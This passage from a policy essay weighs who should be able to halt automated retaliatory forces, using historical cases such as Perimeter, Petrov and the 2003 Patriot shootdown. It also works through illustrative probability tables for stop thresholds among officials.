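Santoro and Glosserman disagree with Healey and insist that deterrence is the harder problem today. Their disagreement matters for automated conventional forces because, in the earlier conventional example, retaliation had to be more than 50% likely to deter, which would remove much of the gap between Healey's two numbers.

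### A second person's consent to launch

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. He identifies himself to the Pentagon's command centre with codes from a card, and the centre sends his order directly to the crews (War on the Rocks). Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the system's designers wanted it to enable a quick launch, not to block one.

Some people would require a second official to agree before a launch order takes effect. That official could veto the order but could not stop a missile that had already left its silo.

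The Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed the president's authority to order a nuclear strike on 14 November 2017. The committee's *Corker Statement at Hearing* cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that neither this committee nor its House counterpart had specifically examined the subject since 1976. The chairman, Bob Corker, denied that he was targeting anyone in particular, but Democrats were open about their concern. Lincoln Daily News' *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority* (2017) quotes Senator Chris Murphy as calling President Trump "so unstable" and "so volatile" that he might order a strike that went against the country's interests.

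The three witnesses were more cautious. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reports that they said the system already had several layers of safeguards and review, and that they advised Congress to be careful about changing it. The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) reports that one of them, the political scientist Peter Feaver, began with the "always/never dilemma", the conflict between reliable launch and safe control that Avin and Amadae also describe.

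Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told Senator Ben Cardin that the head of the command could refuse a nuclear order that failed the legal tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality. Kehler expected a "very difficult conversation" to follow such a refusal, according to PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*.

Blair's description of the chain of command makes this safeguard look weaker. A refusal can stop a launch only if it comes from someone who has to pass the order on or carry it out. The Pentagon sends the launch order to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time, so the crews do not need to wait for the general's approval. He might talk the president out of a launch beforehand, if the president consults him, but once the order has gone out, he would have to countermand it faster than the crews could carry it out.

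A second official with a formal veto would be well placed to stop a launch, but the effect on retaliation depends on whether silence counts as consent. Suppose the president would order a justified retaliation 90% of the time, the second official would support the order 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance of reaching the second official before the deadline. Retaliation is then about 65% likely if the launch needs the official's consent and about 83% likely if it goes ahead unless the official objects. The second rule keeps most of the threat's credibility, but it would make it easier for the president to act alone in a sudden crisis.

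Reaching a second official could be hard. According to von Hippel, the American policy of launching on warning may leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide, while Strategic Command presses him to launch if it believes the attack is real. The second official would be under the same pressure.

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a second person's approval only when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. Murphy was mainly worried about first use, and if an enemy used nuclear weapons, the president could still respond alone. The loss of credibility would then affect allies who count on the United States to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack is about to overwhelm them. Healey considered such allies the hardest to reassure.

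The hearing did not end the president's sole authority, and in 2024 von Hippel was still describing the decision as the president's. The senators and witnesses were discussing what Americans should fear from their own system. We can only guess how North Korea's leaders judged the debate, if they followed it.

### Stops that belong to suppliers and allies

The ten officials at least work for the state whose weapons they can stop. A modern force may also depend on a foreign government or company that can stop it by withdrawing something it needs. This power can exist without a statute, and the state may not know how far it extends.

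This problem became familiar in 2022, when reports appeared of limits on coverage by Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, in areas where Ukrainian forces wanted to operate. A drone that needs a satellite link cannot fight where there is no coverage, but one that continues on its own after losing contact would be unaffected. Greater autonomy can therefore free a force from this kind of stop, but it would also put the force beyond its own officials' control if their orders used the same link.

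In 2025 some Europeans worried that the United States might be able to disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. Even without a secret switch, a supplier can limit the use of an aircraft by withholding spare parts and software updates. This would take effect slowly, so a country with a stock of parts could still carry out the opening strikes of its retaliation.

The worry depended on politics as well as engineering. Freedman, writing for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in 2025, observes that Trump had thought about leaving NATO in his first term and that, although he now denied any such plan, confidence in the United States as an ally had fallen. Freedman adds that Trump's statements gave little indication of what he would do in an emergency. An allied government that is unsure whether the United States would help it may also be unsure whether the United States would obstruct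 it.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a dispute over the limits that a supplier may place on military uses of its software. Military planners can read a contractual limit in advance and use another product for the forbidden task, but they have much less protection against a supplier that changes its mind and cuts off its service during a war.

A stop held by a supplier may weaken a threat more than one held by an official, because the supplier has less reason to let the retaliation continue. The attack did not hit the supplier's cities, and the supplier gains little from the state's reputation for keeping its word. The attacker can also offer the supplier something, such as market access, or threaten its satellites. But the supplier has a reputation to protect too, since abandoning one customer in a war would make it harder to sell to others.

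These disputes mainly show what people who depend on the supplier fear. European politicians' public complaints don't show whether an adversary was counting on Washington or a company to intervene or had ignored the possibility. The nuclear cases have much the same limitation. SAC's reported fear of stolen codes shows why it rejected destruct devices, but not whether Soviet leaders would have been bolder if it had accepted them. The Soviet protests about bombers do come from an adversary, but Soviet officials wrote them for foreign readers.

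## What an adversary can know about a halt

The neighbour acts on what it believes about the drones, which may be wrong. A halt weakens deterrence only if the neighbour suspects it exists, and even a mistaken suspicion can do great harm. If the legislature has removed every means of stopping the drones but the neighbour thinks a general secretly kept one, it may attack and start a war that the state cannot call off.

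Critics of easy stopping and advocates of irrevocable retaliation both rely on the adversary being well informed. The critics' argument works only if the adversary knows about the halt and expects someone to use it. The advocates have to convince the adversary that no halt exists, which is much harder.

### Proving that nobody can stop the drones

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, compare a state that ties its hands with automation but cannot show it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. He can no longer turn, and the other driver doesn't know it. An automated force's behavior depends on its software, which is hard to demonstrate before a war. They conclude that the state would lose flexibility and make the crisis more dangerous.

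A state can show that a halt exists by stopping the drones once while the neighbour watches. Showing that none exists is harder, because the state would have to rule out every possible way of stopping them. It could stage an exercise in which an official orders a stop and the drones fly on, but that would prove only that this official's order doesn't work. A programmer might have added a second command that only the president knows. The state might also shoot down its own drones, or never switch them on.

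Inspectors could read the code, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share it, because an enemy might discover a weakness. If the neighbour read the code to confirm there was no stop command, it might also learn how to hide its aircraft from the drones' sensors.

The inspectors would also need to know that the code they had read would still be running a month later. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that either country could retarget its missiles in ten seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target. An inspector who confirmed that the missiles were aimed elsewhere would therefore have learned very little about where they would be aimed a few hours later.

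Hardware is easier to check, since a drone with no radio receiver cannot receive a stop order. But if a drone uses radio for anything else, such as navigation, its receiver could also pick up a hidden stop command.

### The incentive to bluff

If enemies fear automated retaliation more than retaliation ordered by humans, a state can gain by claiming that its retaliation is automated while secretly keeping an override. Schwartz and Horowitz point out this incentive and add that leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions. Adversaries therefore have two reasons to doubt the claim.

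Suppose, with invented figures, that one state in twenty would really make its retaliation unstoppable. If all the others would claim the same, the neighbour learns nothing from the claim and still puts the chance at 5%. If only a fifth of the others would dare to lie, a claim has a 21% chance of being true. Suppose also that a state with a secret override would always use it. A 21% chance is then enough for the earlier nuclear threat, which needed more than 10%, but far too low for the conventional one, which needed more than 50%.

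This fits Schwartz and Horowitz's view that an enemy only has to think the claim might be true. They suggest that a state could test its system, announce it publicly or tell the enemy about it in private. A leader who lies in public risks his reputation, and a state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone later. The claim is also easier to believe from a leader who is losing a war and ready to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust his army. Spies and intercepted messages may help the enemy find out whether it is true.

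A test showing that the system fires without an order does not prove that nobody can stop it. The risk that bluffing poses to a leader's reputation is also smaller than it looks, because a bluff that deters the enemy may never be discovered. Intelligence is probably the best evidence of whether anyone can stop the system. The British experiments treated that intelligence as certain, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of doubt about it to future research.

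But intelligence agencies can mislead their own governments. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to warn when the United States was close to decisive military superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results reinforced those fears. If the neighbour's leaders are convinced that democracies are weak, their spies may send far more reports about nervous ministers than about unreliable radio links.

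A state could also be deliberately vague, as the United States is about whether it would defend Taiwan. Schwartz and Horowitz note that vagueness keeps the enemy uncertain, with less risk to the state's reputation and less danger of escalation than an open announcement.

### Instructions that the opponent cannot see

Economists have studied a similar problem with hired agents. Schelling's negotiator gains by sending an agent with firm instructions, provided the other side knows them. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract the opponent cannot see does not work as a commitment when everyone knows that some contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and when the agent has the same preferences over income and effort as the principal who hires him. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if the principal had played the game himself.

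An opponent cannot react to an instruction it cannot see, so the principal can replace a tough instruction with a more convenient one without changing the opponent's behaviour. Because the opponent knows this, it ignores any talk of tough instructions.

The same reasoning applies to a secret override. In an earlier example, cancelling a strike saved the state 10. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the neighbour attacks regardless of what it believes. An override is then worth 0.5 to the state on average. If the neighbour can't detect the override, it does no harm to deterrence, so the state should install it. The neighbour can make the same calculation and will assume that the state has an override, even if the state has honestly left it out.

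Katz expects his conditions to fail in practice most of the time. When they do, a clause that the principal adds only to manage the agent may also commit the agent credibly. Something similar may be true of Strategic Air Command's reported refusal to fit destruct charges to its missiles. An enemy that knew the command feared sabotage had reason to believe, even without inspecting a missile, that nobody could destroy the missiles in flight. Likewise, a claim that drones have no stop command would be easier to believe if their designers were known to fear hackers.

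Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, consider an opponent who can see that a player has hired an agent but cannot see the contract. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Without an agent, the responder would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder can hire an agent on a tough contract, which rewards refusing a low offer, or a weak one, under which the agent accepts any offer. Offering $1 earns the proposer $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 earns her $1 either way. She should therefore offer $5 only if she is at least 80% sure that the contract is tough.

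They argue that she has good reason to be sure, because nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer he would have accepted himself. A neighbour might similarly infer that a state which spends heavily on automated retaliation must want something soldiers can't provide. This inference is weaker for drones, since a state may buy them only to spare its soldiers.

The argument also depends on nobody changing the contract after the game has started. A human agent can refuse new terms, but a government can rewrite its software on its own, so a machine with secret instructions may be a less convincing agent than a person. The state could make changes harder by requiring several people to approve them, but it would also have to prove to the neighbour that this rule was in force.

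### Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

Perimeter is the best-known real case of a hidden commitment. It became an open secret only in 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum. Before then, it could not have deterred an American president who did not know it existed.

The journalist Nicholas Thompson compared the Soviet doomsday machine with the American command aircraft that stayed in the air around the clock. In an interview on KPBS (2009), he said that the United States had told the Soviet Union about those aircraft to deter it. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes his three explanations for the Soviet silence. The Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would disable the system if they knew of it, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves". The first two explain why the Soviets might have given up the chance to deter the United States,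 but only the third gives the system a purpose it could serve in secret, which was to let Soviet leaders wait out a doubtful warning.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave some support to this view in a 1992 interview. He said that Soviet planners had built their forces on the idea of launching once an American attack was under way, "not on the idea of deterrence", though he conceded that the political leaders might have thought differently. The interview appears as a summary from notes in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

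The Soviets kept the system secret, but they could have planned to announce it in a crisis, since Korobushin said that it was off and that they would activate it only then. However, a government also has the strongest motive to bluff in a crisis, and the Americans would have had little time to check the claim.

The accounts also disagree about how many people could have stopped Perimeter from firing. Korobushin said that nobody would have needed to push a button. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, described a single man in a bunker, while Field counted three officers. Horowitz and colleagues found that some former officials denied that the Soviet Union had ever put a dead hand into operation, though those officials may have meant a fully automatic one. If researchers could not settle this after the Soviet Union collapsed and its officers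 began giving interviews, an American president in 1985 would have had very little chance of settling it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described the system to him.

Telling the enemy may not help either, because the enemy may misunderstand. Korobushin said that one of the signs that had made the Soviets fear an American attack was the American flying command posts, which used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. If these were the aircraft Thompson meant, the Soviets had learned of a system for guaranteeing retaliation and took it as preparation for a first strike.

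### The Dead Hand on Telegram

In the summer of 2025 President Trump gave Russia 50 days to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine, then cut the deadline to about ten days. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of its Security Council, called each ultimatum a step towards war, and Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", as Oelofse (2025) reports in *Ukraine updates*.

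The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". He did not say at first which of Medvedev's remarks had provoked him. He later told the broadcaster Newsmax that Medvedev should not have mentioned the Dead Hand, according to Avaz's *Tramp progovorio o slanju podmornica bliže Rusiji*.

American officials had not taken Medvedev's comments as a serious threat, according to Reuters' *Trump orders nuclear submarines moved after Russian 'provocative statements'* (2025). Outsiders could not check the claims the two sides had exchanged, and the Navy would not say whether any submarine had moved. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said that American submarines were always in a position to strike Russia, and the Kremlin's spokesman made much the same point, as DW reported.

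The exchange is weak evidence about automated threats. Medvedev did not say that the system was switched on, what would trigger it or whether anyone could stop it. Trump responded with a threat of his own, but the two men were already quarrelling. Kristensen warned that Trump was creating a "commitment trap" by raising expectations that he might use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think the same risk to reputation could make a public claim about automation believable.

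Medvedev was still making nuclear threats in November 2026, according to Cole (2026) in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*. Cole adds that technical problems and delays have reportedly affected some of the weapons Putin announced in 2018. Medvedev's continued threats and these reported setbacks give listeners reasons to doubt the next Russian claim about an automatic system.

### A public halt and a missing one

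A state can show that it has the ten-official law much more easily than it can show that it has no halt. The legislature debates the law in public, newspapers print the officials' names, and the officials have to learn and practise the procedure. Such a halt would also be hard to hide. If each official had a 5% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would reveal it that year. A president who kept an override to himself would face a much lower risk of leaks.

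The neighbour will readily believe that the halt exists, which supports the critics of easy stopping. If the state later says it has repealed the halt, the neighbour may not believe it, since the state could secretly keep one of the ten switches.

But the critics may overestimate how much the law weakens deterrence. Suppose that without the law the state claims nobody can stop its drones, but the neighbour thinks there is an 80% chance that the president has a secret override and a 50% chance that he would use it if he had one. The neighbour then puts the chance of retaliation at 60%. The law lowers that estimate to 35%, using the earlier figure for ten officials. This is a drop of 25 percentage points, compared with 65 if the neighbour had fully believed the claim.

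Advocates of irrevocable retaliation have a worse problem, which is that a state may be unable to prove it has removed every override. If the state in this example removed them all but could not prove it, the neighbour's estimate would stay at 60%. The state would take on the full risk of a mistake it could not stop and gain no extra deterrence.

An attacker who plans to rely on the halt must believe that it exists, that a stop order would reach every drone, and that the state has not secretly exempted, say, fifteen of them. The last point is hard to prove because it is another claim that something does not exist. The remaining doubt supports the argument that a risk of retaliation is enough to deter, though mainly for nuclear threats.

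The same doubt is a problem for supporters of a visible halt, who want the neighbour to trust that the attacks will end if it complies. The state could let the neighbour pick drones at random and watch an official stop them in flight. If ten drones in a fleet of a hundred ignored stop orders, a test of twenty would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But a test in which every drone stopped would reassure a neighbour that was planning to attack and hoping the drones would be stopped. The state could also change the software the day after the test.

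Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are just as hard to check, because they amount to a claim that no automatic launch system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify. They still favour one, because breaking a formal public promise would do a government more harm. They also want each country to write the ban into its own law. A government could still build such a system in secret, but it would have to find engineers and officers willing to break the law and keep quiet.

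## Can holders stop a mistaken attack without stopping a real one?

A neighbour that has read and believes the ten-official law still has to guess how the officials would use their power. If they would stop the drones after a software fault but let justified retaliation proceed, the halt prevents accidents and the threat loses little credibility. If they can't tell a mistaken attack from a real one, they can prevent accidents only by also cancelling retaliation the state intended.

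The earlier calculation gave each official a 10% chance of stopping justified retaliation but left out his chance of stopping a mistaken attack. Suppose that chance is 50%, and that the ten officials still decide independently. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. If any one official can stop the force, justified retaliation goes ahead 35% of the time, as before. A mistaken attack goes ahead only if all ten let it pass, which has a probability of 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%, so this law would prevent almost every mistaken attack.

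### Requiring three officials to agree

Now suppose the force stops only if at least three of the ten officials order it to. The attack goes ahead if zero, one or two officials order a stop, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those three cases.

| Officials who order a stop | Chance if the retaliation is justified | Chance if the attack is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 34.9% | 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 0.1% |
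| Exactly one | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> = 38.7% | 10 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 1.0% |
| Exactly two | 45 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 19.4% | 45 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 4.4% |
| Total | 93.0% | 5.5% |

The 10 is the number of ways to choose one official from ten, and the 45 is the number of ways to choose two. The same method gives the results for other stop thresholds.

| Officials needed for a stop | Justified retaliation goes ahead | Mistaken attack goes ahead |
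|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 74% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 38% |

Requiring three officials instead of one to stop an attack makes the threat far more credible, but it also makes a mistaken attack 56 times as likely to go ahead. If the drones wrongly began an attack once every ten years, a mistaken attack would continue about once in 10,000 years under the one-official rule and about once in 180 years under the three-official rule.

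The best threshold therefore depends on how credible the threat has to be. In the nuclear example, where a chance of retaliation above 10% was enough, the state can let any one official stop the force. If the attacker is deterred only by a chance above 50%, the state has to require two officials. To reach the 95% that Healey gave for reassuring allies, it would have to require four, and about one mistaken attack in six would then go ahead.

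*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies the same trade-off in committees that approve or reject proposals. A committee that needs unanimous approval blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones. Letting any one official stop the drones is the same as requiring unanimity and counting silence as approval. Li and Hai show that the rule for approval should get stricter as wrongly approving a proposal becomes more harmful. For an automated force, the worse a mistaken attack would be, the fewer people it should take to stop one.

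No threshold can make up for officials who can't reliably tell a mistaken attack from justified retaliation. Suppose ten officials decide independently, and each tries to stop a mistaken attack 50% of the time and justified retaliation 40% of the time. If it takes three of them to stop an attack, mistaken attacks go ahead 5.5% of the time and justified retaliation 17% of the time. Raising the threshold to five lets justified retaliation go ahead 63% of the time, but mistaken attacks then go ahead 38% of the time.

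### When everyone sees the same screen

Real officials may all get their information from one display, so a single fault can fool them all. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on multi-agent teams, gives an example of shared error that fits two halt holders who are each wrong 20% of the time. Both miss a mistaken attack 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together, in which case the second holder adds no protection.

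Justified retaliation is more likely to go ahead when holders think alike, as the earlier calculation for ten officials showed. With these two holders, thinking alike lowers the chance that at least one wrongly stops it from 36% to 20%.

The loss of safety is much larger with ten officials. Suppose that one false alarm in five is so convincing that nobody would stop the attack. In the other four, each official independently stops it 62.5% of the time, so his average is still 50%. If any one official can stop the attack, a mistaken one now goes ahead 20% of the time instead of 0.1%. If it takes three officials to stop it, the figure is 21% instead of 5.5%. Adding more officials would not bring either figure below 20%.

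*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group with shared errors is worth. If *n* people vote and *γ* is the correlation between any two of them, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, ten officials are worth about five, and with 0.3 fewer than three. The formula measures how much the share of votes varies, so it is only a rough guide to a rule under which a single vote decides.

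A state could have several AI programs check each other to avoid shared human error, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed for nuclear warning, but the programs may also share errors. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. When they asked one model the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated. For models from different families, the underlying scores that Li and Hai inferred from the votes still had an average correlation of about 0.6. Missile-warning software may behave differently, but a designer should not assume that different programs will make independent mistakes.

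One faulty source can send a false warning to many people at once, as happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, sent the Pentagon and military commands false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. Some of these warnings led to alert actions by bomber and missile forces. It also quotes a memoir in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received such a warning by telephone at night. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Nine more people receiving the same call would have added little protection.

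A separate source of information was more useful. In November 1979, officers exposed the false alarm by checking the warning sensors' own data, which showed no attack. In the invented state, an official who can telephone the port that the drones report is under attack may be more useful than several officials who watch the drones' display.

### Petrov's even odds

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported five American missile launches. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer gave the warning its "highest" confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction to his superiors. According to RFE/RL, the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered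 out such reflections had failed.

Petrov had reasons beyond the "funny feeling" he later described. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and radar had not confirmed the launches. His case shows that a person under great pressure can reject a warning that a computer rates as reliable, but not that he could tell a false alarm from a real one. If his even odds were right, half of all such warnings would be real, and an officer who always reported a malfunction would dismiss those too.

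That mistake might have harmed the Soviet Union less than it seems. Soviet forces were built mainly to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, so they could still have responded once explosions showed the report was wrong. Petrov also had no power to stop a launch himself. He supplied information to leaders several levels of command above him, and analysts disagree about whether they would have launched on a warning alone.

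Petrov was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. He believed that any of his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, a group of ten officers from his team, including him, would have contained only one who would not have raised it.

Such a sceptic is most useful under a rule that lets any one person stop the force. Suppose one of ten officials would stop a mistaken attack 95% of the time and the other nine only 5% of the time each. If any one of them can stop it, the mistaken attack goes ahead about 3% of the time. If three must agree, it goes ahead 93% of the time, because the sceptic can rarely find two others to join him. A state that requires three votes therefore needs several people who are likely to question the machine, preferably with different careers and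 training.

### A Patriot crew with one minute

On the night of 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

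The inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew.

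A second person at the same radar might well have made the same mistake. Someone who could see the wider airspace would have had a better chance of catching it, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that more information about the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

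People can also reject a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. A halt holder who distrusts the software might likewise stop a response to a real attack.

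### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

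Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. So a short course on AI might make a halt holder defer to the machine more than no course would, while practice at the task itself might help him trust his own judgement. But changing an answer was not always an error, because the advice was sometimes right.

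In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians did so in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

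Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, because the civilians answered three years earlier and the cadets were volunteers who did much better in the practice rounds. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Switching more often is sensible if the description is true, but a state that oversells its software to its halt holders will make them less useful.

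The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures may overstate distrust of the AI. If each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, there would be about 524 trials, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every such round, so some cadets who "rejected" the advice may have been right from the start and had nothing to change.

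Neither experiment supplies the two rates in the calculation. The participants responded to an adviser, whereas a halt holder has to interrupt a machine that is already acting. His typical mistake is to do nothing because no alarm has told him to act, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such errors of omission. The participants' cities were not under attack either. A state could run drills that mix false alarms with simulated attacks and record how often its officials halt the machine in each case, but drills would not reproduce the fear and anger of a real war.

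### How much time the holders have

The calculations so far assume that all ten officials can decide before the attack does its damage. If each has only a one in five chance of hearing about the attack, understanding it and sending an order in time, each official's chance of stopping a mistaken attack falls from 50% to 10%, and the chance of stopping justified retaliation falls from 10% to 2%.

| Officials needed for a stop | Time available | Justified retaliation goes ahead | Mistaken attack goes ahead |
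|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for all ten | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1 | Enough for about two | 82% | 35% |
| 3 | Enough for all ten | 93% | 5.5% |
| 3 | Enough for about two | 99.9% | 93% |

With so little time, the three-official rule stops hardly any mistaken attacks, and the force is almost impossible to call off. The one-official rule now makes the threat credible and still stops about two-thirds of mistaken attacks. If the attack lasts only seconds, as in the exchanges between opposing swarms, even one official is too slow to stop it.

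With more time, more officials can act, and each has better evidence, as the Patriot crew would have had if they had waited. Suppose an extra hour raised each official's chance of stopping a mistaken attack from 50% to 80% and left the chance of stopping justified retaliation at 10%. If it took three officials to halt an attack, fewer than one mistaken attack in 10,000 would continue beyond that hour, while justified retaliation would still continue 93% of the time. The halt would not undo the damage from the first hour.

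Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation can link one action so closely to the next that people have little time to intervene. People who rely on automation may also lose the skill they need to take over. Kahn and colleagues report that an American targeting system called Maven let a unit of about twenty people match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller unit works faster, but it has far fewer people who might notice a mistake and object.

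### Nuclear retaliation and drone campaigns

For nuclear missiles, the only useful time to stop an attack is before launch, and the officials will probably depend on the same few warning sensors. Requiring three of them to agree on a stop could then be useless against a false alarm. A state that can survive a first strike would do better to wait for explosions before it fires, since a false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight on clouds, produces none. If it insists on launching on warning, it should let any one official block the launch and give at least one of them a source of information that the others lack. Its threat would still be credible enough to deter an attack on its homeland in the earlier examples, but not enough to meet Healey's standard for reassuring allies.

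Drones that fight for days allow a higher threshold for stopping them, and they need one because conventional retaliation has to be more likely in order to deter. The legislature could also divide the power in two, so that each official could pause the attacks once for an hour and any three could end them. Nervous individuals could then delay the attacks by at most ten hours in total, and a lone sceptic would have time to show two colleagues what he had seen. As with a circuit breaker for swarms, the state would have to keep its air defences running during the pause. Once the officials began to talk, their judgements would no longer be independent, which would help if one of them had better evidence and hurt if the most senior of them was wrong.
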